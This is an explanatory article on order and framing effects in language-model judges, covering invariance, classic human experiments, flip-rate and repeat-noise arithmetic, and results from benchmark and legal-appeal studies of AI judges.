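# Order and framing effects in language-model judgments

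## What are order and framing effects, and how are they measured?

Order and framing effects are changes in a judgment caused by how a case is presented, not by its substance. Rearranging the same material can produce an order effect, and rewording the same question can produce a framing effect. Psychologists have studied both in people since the 1940s. Researchers now study them in large language models too, because these models do a good deal of the judging that people used to do.

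An AI judge is a language model used to score, compare or decide between texts, answers or parties. Developers use AI judges to rank models and to select the preference data used to train new ones, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters*. In the usual format, pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models both tasks on the same 29 questions. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges frequently named a winner when they had to compare. When two answers are nearly equal, something other than quality can easily determine a forced choice.

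AI judges can also decide between parties to a dispute. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals on which the human judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Language models wrote arguments for both sides, and a range of models then decided the cases. The deciding models had to answer the legal question themselves, with the arguments as help, rather than score a debate. The cases also had no agreed correct answer, because competent judges had disagreed on every one.

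### Definitions

Suppose an AI judge compares two summaries of a news article, one by model X and one by model Y. It prefers X's summary when it reads that one first, but prefers Y's when the summaries are swapped and nothing else changes. This change in verdict is an order effect. "Verdict" here means which summary won, not which position it was in, so the verdict changed even though the judge picked the first summary both times. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip the same way, by the identity of the preferred response.

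Position bias is a systematic preference for one slot, regardless of what is in it. For example, a judge has position bias if it compares 100 pairs of summaries in both orders and picks the first-shown summary 140 times out of 200. A preference for what comes first is called primacy, and a preference for what comes last is called recency. A judge can have strong order effects without position bias if it favors the first slot in some pairs and the second slot in others.

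An AI judge shows a framing effect if, given the same file on a rental deposit dispute, it answers yes to both "Should the tenant get the deposit back?" and "Should the landlord keep the deposit?" The facts and the two possible outcomes are the same in both versions, but the first answer gives the deposit to the tenant and the second gives it to the landlord.

### The invariance standard

These changes look like errors because they violate a principle that decision theorists call invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) state it in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They compared invariance with three other principles of rational choice. Theorists had given up some of those when evidence about human behaviour contradicted them, but everyone accepted invariance, to the point that most theories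 assume it without stating it.

One of their experiments shows what a person can lose by violating it. They offered 150 people two choices at the same time, one between possible gains and one between possible losses. The options that 73% of them picked combined to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another combination, which only 3% picked, gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the same combinations with the amounts already added up, people always chose the better one.

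*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applies the principle to AI judges that compare two answers. It represents each judgment as a signed number and requires the sign to reverse when the answers are swapped. If the judge prefers the answer shown first in one order, it should prefer the answer shown second in the other.

Probability theory gives the same result for evidence. Suppose that two explanations of an event start at even odds, 1:1. One piece of evidence is three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so it triples the odds. Another is half as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so it halves them. A reader who sees the favourable evidence first goes from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 3:2, while a reader who sees the unfavourable evidence first goes from 1:1 to 1:2 and then to 3:2. Both end with a 60% probability for the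 first explanation.

The result also holds when pieces of evidence overlap, as long as the reader judges each item by how much it adds to what came before. Suppose two witnesses would each triple the odds if they testified alone, but they have compared notes, so the second to testify raises the odds by only a third. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 4/3 = 4, whoever goes first.

Invariance to order is necessary for a good judge, but not sufficient. A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes the swap test perfectly and may still be wrong half the time. The test detects verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, but it doesn't measure whether the other verdicts are correct.

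### When order carries information

All of this assumes that the order gives the judge no information, but it often does. In a debate, whether the judge is a person or a model, the second speaker can answer the first. "My opponent has not mentioned the cost" is a fair point only if the opponent has already spoken. Swapping the two speeches therefore changes what they mean, even though the wording stays the same. Letting the other side speak first and having both sides write new speeches is a different experiment, because it changes the material as well as the order.

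The order in which an advocate presents a case can also be evidence. A lawyer who opens with a procedural objection and gets to the facts on page nine may be signalling that the facts are weak. The order of events in a witness's account can matter too, because a threat made before a payment has different implications from one made after it.

In such cases, the order is one more piece of evidence, with its own multiplier on the odds. The multiplier is 1, and has no effect, when a coin toss or a computer program decided who came first. The cleanest tests of order therefore use answers that were written independently and let the experimenter set the order. A change of verdict in these tests has little or no justification. At most, a judge that isn't told how the order was chosen might assume that people list the better option first, and saying in the instructions that the order is random rules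 that out. In trials with real advocates or real chronologies, some of the changes may be legitimate, so the share of verdicts that changed is an upper limit on the share of errors.

### Experiments on people

The social psychologist Asch (1946) gave the classic demonstration of an order effect in *Forming Impressions of Personality*. He read 34 people a list of words describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a problem case whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch then read both lists to a new group of 24, starting with the one that began with "envious", and 14 of them said their impression had changed. Some of the other ten said they had waited for the end of the list before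 forming an impression.

Asch thought that the opening words set a direction and that listeners fitted the later words to it, so that "impulsive" came across as a strength in one list and a weakness in the other. He thought the effect depended on how the content of the early words bore on the content of the later ones, not on position alone. A follow-up supports him, though less clearly. When he put a single doubtful word, "evasive", at the end of a favourable list, some listeners pushed it into the background, but others reported that it undid their whole impression.

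The effect seems to be weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2018 study by Sullivan that found a small primacy effect. Sullivan found no evidence that the effect arises because listeners treat the order as a signal from the speaker. So the possibility that order might carry information does not clearly justify the effect in people either.

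Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from around 1990, predicts the opposite pattern for conflicting evidence. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes the model as one in which people adjust their current belief with each new item. The size of the adjustment depends on contrast, so the stronger the belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. The model predicts strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect when all the evidence points the same way.

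A simplified version with round numbers shows why. In this version, a bad item removes half of the current belief, and a good item closes half of the gap to certainty. From a starting belief of 50%, a good item followed by a bad one moves the belief to 75% and then 37.5%. A bad item followed by a good one moves it to 25% and then 62.5%, so the last item has the larger effect in both orders. If both items are good, and one closes half of the gap while the other closes a fifth, the belief ends at 80% in either order.

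Tests have mostly supported Hogarth and Einhorn's model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when evidence conflicted. These effects were larger when the items differed more in value, and some remained even after training meant to help people understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial over many trials with feedback. They still showed order effects, and the results generally fitted the model's predictions. The human literature gives no single direction to expect from a language model, since Asch's listeners gave more weight to what came first, and people who weigh conflicting evidence piece by piece tend to give more weight to what came last.

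Tversky and Kahneman describe the standard example of framing, an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and all 100 live through radiation, with further figures for survival after one year and five years. Others read the same statistics as deaths: 10 die during or just after surgery and none during radiation. In the survival version 18% preferred radiation, and in the mortality version 44% did. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than clinic patients. Their earlier paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), presents a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of people "saved", 72% of respondents preferred rescuing 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of rescuing all 600. When the same options were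 described in terms of deaths, most preferred the gamble.

### Flips, first picks and ties

To test an AI judge for order effects, an experimenter shows it each pair twice, once in each order. If ties are not allowed, four things can happen:

| Choice with X first | Choice with Y first | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | X, then X | Stable |
| Second | First | Y, then Y | Stable |
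| First | First | X, then Y | Flip: "first both times" |
| Second | Second | Y, then X | Flip: "second both times" |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes when the order is reversed. The first-pick rate is the share of all choices that go to the answer shown first. If each answer comes first equally often, a first-pick rate of 50% means no net preference for either position. Otherwise, the rate is hard to interpret, because the better answers may have come first more often.

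The two rates measure different things, as an invented example with 100 pairs makes plain:

| | Judge one | Judge two |
|---|---|---|
| Stable verdicts | 60 | 60 |
| First both times | 30 | 20 |
| Second both times | 10 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| First-pick rate | 60% | 50% |

The first-pick rates come from 200 choices. A stable pair contributes one first pick, a "first both times" pair contributes two and a "second both times" pair none. Judge one therefore has 60 + 60 = 120 first picks and judge two has 60 + 40 = 100. The flip rate depends on the sum of the two kinds of flip, while the first-pick rate depends on the difference between them. Reporting only judge two's first-pick rate of 50% would therefore hide the fact that its verdict changed with the order on 40 of the 100 pairs.

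Real judges vary in the same way. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three of them on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and set aside ties and pairs with consistent verdicts. Of the 908 pairs that remained for Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge chose the second slot in both orders in 794 and the first slot in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, with 68 going to the second slot, 38 to the first and 36 following no clear pattern. *BayesJudge* estimates DeepSeek-V4-Flash's position bias at close to zero and calls it negligible. That is a fair description of the average, but position still decided the winner in 106 pairs.

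The first-pick rate sets a minimum for the flip rate. If it is 10 points away from 50%, at least 20% of the pairs must have flipped. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families of openly available models compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The first-pick rate was 77.8%. Leaving ties aside, this implies that at least roughly 56% of pairs flipped, which is close to the 55.4% they counted. In nearly all of the flipped pairs, then, the judge must have picked whichever answer came first.

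*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead reports position consistency, the share of valid cases where the same answer wins in every order. With two answers, this is 100% minus the flip rate. The paper also scores preference fairness from −1, when the judge always picks the first answer, to 1, when it always picks the last. A judge can score 0 because it never flips or because its flips cancel out, so readers need both numbers. Across the 15 judges studied, bias varied considerably by judge and by task.

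Any flip rate should be reported alongside the share of ties, because a judge can avoid flipping by declaring ties. A judge that always answers "tie" has a flip rate of zero and is useless. Awuni and colleagues saw nearly this with Falcon 40B, which they left out of their main results. It declared a tie 88.5% of the time, against an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose judge two is allowed to declare ties and does so, in both orders, for 30 of the 40 pairs on which it used to flip. Its flip rate falls from 40% to 10%, but it is no better at telling the answers apart.

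A tie can come from the judge's verdict or from the scoring rule. Awuni and colleagues follow a common rule and give each answer half a point when a judge reverses itself. Their final scores can therefore be the same for a pair the judge rated equal and a pair on which it reversed its verdict. Some studies also count a change from a win to a tie as a flip and others don't, so two papers can report different flip rates for the same verdicts.

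### Repeat noise

Some verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word, but the output of commercial systems still varies a little between runs. Repeat noise is the rate at which the verdict changes when someone runs the identical prompt again.

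If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability *p* and the other verdict with probability 1 − *p*, independently on each run, then two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is because the usual verdict can come first or second, and each order has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

| Usual verdict (*p*) | Other verdict (1 − *p*) | Two runs disagree, 2*p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% |
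| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Published figures for "stability" come from all three columns, so they are hard to compare. Shi and colleagues' repetition stability is the average of the left column. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the middle column, the share of runs that went against the majority. Its mean was 13.6%, which he describes as about one evaluation in seven changing on a rerun. But if every question had a minority share of 13.6%, two runs would disagree 23.5% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because a few questions accounted for much of the instability. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so his number mixes order effects with repeat noise.

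*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured repeat noise, the right-hand column. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero, and counted how often two runs differed. The rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for the least stable judge. These averages conceal that the disagreements were concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro had repeat noise of about 5% overall, but on the pairs where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. An experimenter who measures noise on easy pairs and order effects on close ones will therefore attribute much of the noise to order. Ayyagari also points out that a provider may store answers and return a saved copy on the second request, which makes the noise look smaller than it is.

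Flips can be attributed to order only if they are more frequent than the flips that occur when the same order is repeated. A judge that ignores order and gives its usual verdict 72% of the time will, on average, produce about 60 stable verdicts, 20 "first both times" and 20 "second both times" in 100 pairs, which matches judge two's results. Judge two may be favouring the first slot in some pairs and the second slot in others, or it may just be erratic, and only repeated runs in the same order can show which. Judge one's results are harder to explain as noise, because noise unrelated to order would favour neither slot. A split as uneven as 30 to 10 would come up by chance about twice in a thousand tries.

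If a judge chooses X with probability *a* when X comes first and with probability *b* when Y comes first, the flip rate exceeds the average repeat noise of the two orders by exactly (*a* − *b*)². For example, if X wins 70% of the time from the first slot and 50% from the second, the flip rate is 50% and the average noise is 46%. The 20-point swing in X's chances puts the flip rate only 4 points above the noise, a difference that a small study will miss. Running each order several times and comparing *a* with *b* directly is a much more sensitive test.

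Awuni and colleagues point out that random wavering over content alone cannot produce a flip rate above 50%, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds that value. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability *q* changes its winner whenever it picks the same slot twice. This happens at rate *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which can approach 100%. Their Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to picking the first slot about 88% of the time. Their Llama and Qwen judges reversed themselves on 47.3% and 42.1% of pairs. Because these rates are below 50%, they are not enough on their own to distinguish noise from mild position bias.

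Random wavering can make up to 50% of judgments inconsistent when there are two possible verdicts, and up to two thirds when ties are allowed as a third. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports inconsistent judgments from Llama 3 8B on 76.2% of 1,120 answer pairs, which is above both limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate on the same test was 25.3%, which could come from either random wavering or an order effect.

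### Labels and wording

Most judging prompts label the first answer "A" and the second "B". Shi and colleagues do so throughout, so when they swap two answers, each answer's label changes along with its position. The swap therefore can't show whether a judge favors the letter A or the first position. The distinction matters because new labels would correct a bias toward the letter but not one toward the position.

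Separating position bias from label bias takes four prompts per pair, while a simple swap takes two. Each option, X and Y, appears first in two of the prompts, once labeled A and once labeled B. Consider a judge that always answers "A". In a simple swap, the first option is always labeled A, so the judge's first-pick rate is 100% and it looks like an extreme case of position bias. Across the four prompts, its first-pick rate is 50% and its rate of choosing the label A is 100%, which shows that the bias is toward the label. If a judge has both biases, averaging over labels isolates the effect of position, and averaging over positions isolates the effect of the label.

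Tests for framing effects use the same arithmetic. The experimenter writes two versions of a question, runs each several times, converts the answers into outcomes and compares the changes with repeat noise. In the deposit dispute, answering "yes" to both questions is like answering "first" both times, because the judge repeats its answer but changes its verdict. Writing two versions that mean the same thing is hard. Tversky and Kahneman's criterion is that the person deciding would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of one problem. "Ninety of 100 patients survive" and "ten of 100 patients die" meet this criterion. "The tenant left the flat dirty" and "the tenant left the flat uninhabitable" do not, because the second alleges more. A judge that treats them differently may be responding to that difference in meaning.

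## How often does an AI judge change its choice when two answers are swapped?

In recent tests, AI judges usually change their choice on between a fifth and a half of the pairs when the two answers are swapped. Individual results range from about one pair in ten to nearly four in five. Some of this variation reflects real differences between judges, and the rest comes from how experimenters chose the pairs and what they counted as a change.

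### The first measurements

Two papers drew attention to the problem in 2023. Shi and colleagues credit one of them, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues), with finding that swapping two answers changes the verdict more often when their scores are similar. The other, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues), introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, from creative writing to math.

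Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of 80 questions to produce pairs of similar answers. Even people could not always tell the two answers in a pair apart. Three AI judges then compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

| Judge | Consistent | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
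| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three judges, but it still changed its verdict on 28 of the 80 pairs when the answers were swapped. When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie, so position seems to have mattered only when the answers differed.

In one example, GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by a smaller model, Vicuna-13B. When GPT-4 read GPT-3.5's list first, it preferred that list as more detailed and cited its advice on dress and language. After the lists were swapped, it preferred Vicuna's as more detailed, cited its advice on titles and eye contact, and described GPT-3.5's as more concise and lacking in depth. Both times, the advice GPT-4 cited was in the list it chose, so someone who read only one of the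 explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

The prompt called the two answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and part of Claude-v1's preference was for one of these names. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the answers, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining inconsistent verdicts favored the second answer more often than the first. GPT-4's consistency hardly changed, going from 65.0% to 66.2%, a difference of one pair.

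Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on math and coding to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues found that judges were often confidently wrong about math. In one case, GPT-4 could solve a problem when asked directly but accepted a wrong answer to it when acting as a judge.

### Fifteen judges, and three answers at a time

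Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges. They report more than 100,000 judgments in the body of their paper and more than 150,000 in the abstract. On MT-Bench, they compared answers from 30 models with those of a single baseline, an early version of Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a collection of software-development tasks, the baseline was a human's work.

On MT-Bench, flip rates ranged from 18% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On DevBench, they ranged from 11% for Llama 3.3 70B to 77% for Claude 3 Haiku, excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, which almost never produced a usable verdict there. A judge's flip rate on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rate on the other. Claude 3 Haiku's rate was 34 points higher on DevBench than on MT-Bench, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 16% on DevBench and 38% on MT-Bench.

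To check whether the flips were just noise, Shi and colleagues ran a sample of prompts three times in the same order. GPT-4o gave practically the same answers every time, yet it flipped on 24% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, so order must account for nearly all of its flips. The paper draws the same conclusion about capable judges in general because their stability scores, which measure the share of runs that agree with the most common verdict, were mostly above 0.85. Those scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because with three runs and two possible answers the score can't fall below two thirds, and a judge choosing at random would average 0.75. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.89 on MT-Bench is compatible with two runs in the same order disagreeing up to 22% of the time, which is about half of its flip rate.

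Four of the judges also had to pick the best of three answers. Each trio appeared in three of its six possible orders, so every answer was in every position once.

| Judge | Consistent with two answers | Consistent with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% |

Some decline in consistency was inevitable because three verdicts had to agree instead of two. A judge that chose at random would be consistent half the time with two answers and one time in nine with three. Relative to that baseline, the first three judges remained fairly consistent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

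We can learn little from the three-answer test about which positions the judges favored, because Shi and colleagues counted a preference for the second or third slot as recency and only a preference for the first as primacy. A judge whose flips were spread evenly over the three slots would therefore seem to prefer late answers.

### Results from 2026

Most of the judges in that study were released in 2024 or earlier, but newer models still flip often. Lech Mazur (@LechMazur on X, 2026) said he built a benchmark to shame AI companies into fixing GPT-5.4's behavior because it had annoyed him so much in his everyday ChatGPT comparisons. Each model compares 193 pairs of lightly edited stories in both orders.

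As of June 2026, Mazur's benchmark covered 36 models. The median flip rate, the share of pairs on which a model changed its choice after the swap, was 41.3%. On average, the models picked the story shown first 64.3% of the time. If every choice named one of the two stories, that average implies an average flip rate of at least 28.6%.

Mazur also remarked that people look less order-biased than AI judges, and he linked to survey research on questions with two response options. But answering a survey question is a different task from choosing between two lightly edited stories, and people might also change their choice often when the stories are swapped.

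Another kind of close pair comes from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted a matching advertisement into a chatbot's reply in each of 258 conversations. The ad went in one of four places: before the text, early in it, late in it or after it. A judge compared two versions of the same reply that differed only in the ad's position and small changes to its wording. It answered one of six questions, such as which version read more smoothly or in which one the ad was easier to notice, and it could declare a tie. To test for order effects, the researchers swapped the two versions in the prompt without moving the ads within the replies.

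The eight judges, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their answer in 31.4% of these comparisons on average. Even the most stable judge did so in 24.4%. The average was 33.9% when the ad had no "sponsored" label and 28.9% when it had one. Ai and colleagues ran each order only once, so an unknown share of these changes would have happened even if the order had stayed the same.

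Longer texts might help a judge by giving it more to go on. Mazur said in April 2026 that he hadn't tested longer stories, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from tests of judges on two collections of long texts. WP-Bench contains pairs of creative pieces in English and Chinese, averaging about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words). MA contains clinical reviews of about 4,800 tokens, which the judges compared for insight. The average answer in MT-Bench has fewer than 200 tokens.

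| Judge | Flip rate on WP-Bench | Flip rate on MA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |

GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed their choices on WP-Bench more often than the 50% limit for random wavering, so position must have driven many of their verdicts. GPT-5.2's rate of 55.6% on MA is too close to that limit to rule out random wavering on a small dataset. Still, the temperature was zero in every run, which makes heavy noise unlikely.

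Story length alone doesn't explain the high rates. Kimi-K2.6 judged the same stories as GPT-4o-mini and changed its choice about a seventh as often. Shi and colleagues, working with shorter texts, found only a very weak relationship between length and position bias.

On WP-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped almost six times as often as Kimi-K2.6 but agreed with the experts' preferences slightly more often, 58.4% of the time compared with 55.9%. Chen and colleagues average accuracy over both orders, so a flipped pair counts as half right. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flipped on 62% of pairs, which contributed 31 points to its accuracy. The other 27.4 points came from the 38% of pairs on which it didn't flip, so about 72% of its stable verdicts were right, leaving aside ties and failed runs. The same calculation gives 57% for Kimi-K2.6.

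Results are similar for translation, though the judges were older models. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to compare two translations of a sentence for faithfulness, fluency and style. In the English-to-Chinese comparisons, about a third of the verdicts on each criterion changed when the translations swapped places. Rates for individual models ranged from 19% for DeepSeek-R1 on fluency to 48.5% for GPT-4o on style.

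Models trained specifically to rank translations had the same weakness. The two larger versions of one such system, MT-Ranker, changed 31.5% and 37.3% of their verdicts when the translations were swapped. Both versions also became less accurate. The largest version's agreement with human annotators fell from 61.6% of pairs to 41.9%.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, by contrast, barely changed. Gao and colleagues combined its verdicts on the three criteria into an overall verdict, which matched the annotators' 65.3% of the time in one order and 65.9% in the other. But swapping the answers changed 23.5% of the overall verdicts. The swap corrected about as many mistakes as it introduced, so anyone comparing only the accuracy figures would have concluded that order made no difference.

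### Judges lean in different directions

Many AI judges prefer whatever comes first, as the early results suggested. On average, models in Mazur's benchmark chose the first story well over 50% of the time, but Mistral Large 3 chose it only 27.4% of the time. Assuming that it always named a winner, it must have changed its choice on at least 45.2% of the pairs when the stories were swapped, which is more than the median model did. Averaging the first-story rate across models understates the problem, because one model's strong preference for the second slot offsets another's preference for the first.

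Two models can favor opposite positions when judging the same material. When Gao and colleagues had models compare translations for style, GPT-4o chose the first-shown translation 70.0% of the time and the second 29.5%. Qwen2.5-72B chose the first 32.8% of the time and the second 63.8%. Each translation appeared equally often in both positions, so translation quality can't explain these preferences.

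Some models favor the same slot across several tests, while others favor different slots depending on the task. GPT-4o favored the first slot on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks and on all three criteria in the translation study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference on MT-Bench but clearly favored the second slot on DevBench. In the translation study, it favored the second slot for fluency and the first for style.

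A judge's model family doesn't reliably predict which position it will favor either. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 2023, at least under its original name, but Claude 3 Haiku strongly favored the second on DevBench, as Claude Haiku 4.5 later did in *BayesJudge*. To find out which position a judge favors, a developer has to test it on the kind of material it will be judging.

### Why the rates can't be ranked against each other

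The experiments used different material and counted different things, so comparing these figures would not show, for instance, that judges are steadier on advertisements than on stories.

| Study | What the judge compared | What counted as a change | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question | Any inconsistent result or unusable output | 35% to 76% |
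| Shi and colleagues, MT-Bench | A model's answer and a fixed opponent's | A different winner | 18% to 43% |
| Ai and colleagues | One reply with the ad in two places | Any change, including to or from a tie | 31% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Two long stories or clinical reviews | Picking the same slot both times | 11% to 79% |
| Gao and colleagues | Two translations, on one criterion | Any change, including to or from a tie | 33% to 34% on average |

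The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of judge. With the same prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of Zheng and colleagues' pairs of near-identical answers, but on 98.8% of pairs in which one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. A study can therefore raise or lower a judge's flip rate by choosing harder or easier pairs.

The flip rate also depends on whether a change from a winner to a tie counts as a flip. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, picks the same slot both times on 20 of them, and goes from naming a winner to declaring a tie on another 20. Its flip rate is 20% under Chen and colleagues' rule and 40% under the rule that Ai and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used.

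A judge may also change its choice less often because it frequently declares ties. In the translation study, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared a tie on 64.8% of its faithfulness judgments and was consistent on 72.0% of pairs, the second-highest rate among the seven judges. On fluency, it declared a tie only 12.2% of the time and was consistent on 55.0% of pairs, the lowest rate of the seven.

Consistency also depends on the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues asked for a score for each answer instead of a winner, GPT-3.5's consistency rose from 46.2% to 55.0%, while GPT-4's fell from 65.0% to 51.2%. GPT-4 therefore went from clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5 to slightly less consistent. Another version of the prompt left out several instructions, including one to avoid position bias. GPT-4's consistency fell by only two pairs out of 80, which suggests that the instruction did little to improve its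 consistency.

How often a judge changes its choice also depends on the number of questions it is asked. On pairs where human annotators clearly preferred one answer, DeepSeek-R1 changed between 26% and 32% of its verdicts on the three separate criteria, compared with 23.5% of its combined verdicts. The verdict on one criterion can flip without changing the overall winner if the other two still agree.

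Comparisons between judges are more reliable within a single study, where every judge sees the same pairs and prompt, but the ranking of the judges may not hold for other material. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 flipped less often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on stories but more often on clinical reviews.

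## Does the order of arguments and evidence change the verdict?

The order of arguments and evidence changes the verdict for many AI judges. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in their legal disputes, the winner changed in 11.2% to 57.8% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway, because models can give different answers to an identical legal question. But 12 of the 20 judges favored one position in the order more consistently than chance would explain. Rearranging the evidence can also change the answer, especially when two documents contradict each other.

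### Fifteen split appeals

Suttle and Lillis used 15 split appeals. They drew the five American cases at random from an existing collection, and the other ten were the most recent split decisions of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and of the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into a few paragraphs.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote 300 arguments of up to 300 words, divided equally between the two sides of every case. The advocate had the facts and the legal question for every argument, and for half of them it also had a summary of the arguments from the real case. No advocate read its opponent's argument, so the order of presentation didn't change what either argument meant.

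The 20 judges were ten pairs of configurations, usually the same model with more and with less reasoning. They ranged from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 down to the small open model Qwen3-8B. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, reasoned step by step, and named the party that should win. The quality of the advocate affected every judge's verdicts. In the most lopsided pairing of advocates, the better one won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

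To test for order effects, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the sides reversed. They chose this pairing because it had the largest gap in persuasiveness, which should make it hard for position to decide the winner. The reversal also swapped the parties' names in the closing question, "which party should prevail: X or Y?", so the test can't separate the effect of argument order from the effect of name order.

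| Judge | Winner changed | Wins for the party presented first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 13.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with thinking | 21.6% | 40.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 40.5% |
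| GPT-5 nano, minimal effort | 57.8% | 51.3% |

Suttle and Lillis think GPT-5 nano at minimal effort struggled to tell strong arguments from weak ones and decided largely at random, and the reversal test supports this explanation. It would explain why the model had earlier looked like one of the most independent judges, with verdicts that depended less than most on which model argued for which side.

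### Which way the verdicts changed

Suttle and Lillis write that eight judges had a significant position bias, but their table shows one for only seven. The eighth, Gemini with the larger thinking budget, chose the party presented first 51.3% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.743).

Their test also misses some biases because it counts all of a judge's choices, including stable verdicts, which favor neither position. The published percentages are consistent with about 116 pairs per judge, which makes it possible to calculate how many flips went each way.

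Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed its verdict with the order in 21 pairs, choosing the party presented second both times in 18 and the party presented first both times in three. If order made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in a thousand tries, yet the published test gives p = 0.057, just short of significance. Comparing each judge's split with chance in the same way shows a significant preference in 12 of the 20 judges (eight for the second position and four for the first), while chance alone would produce about one.

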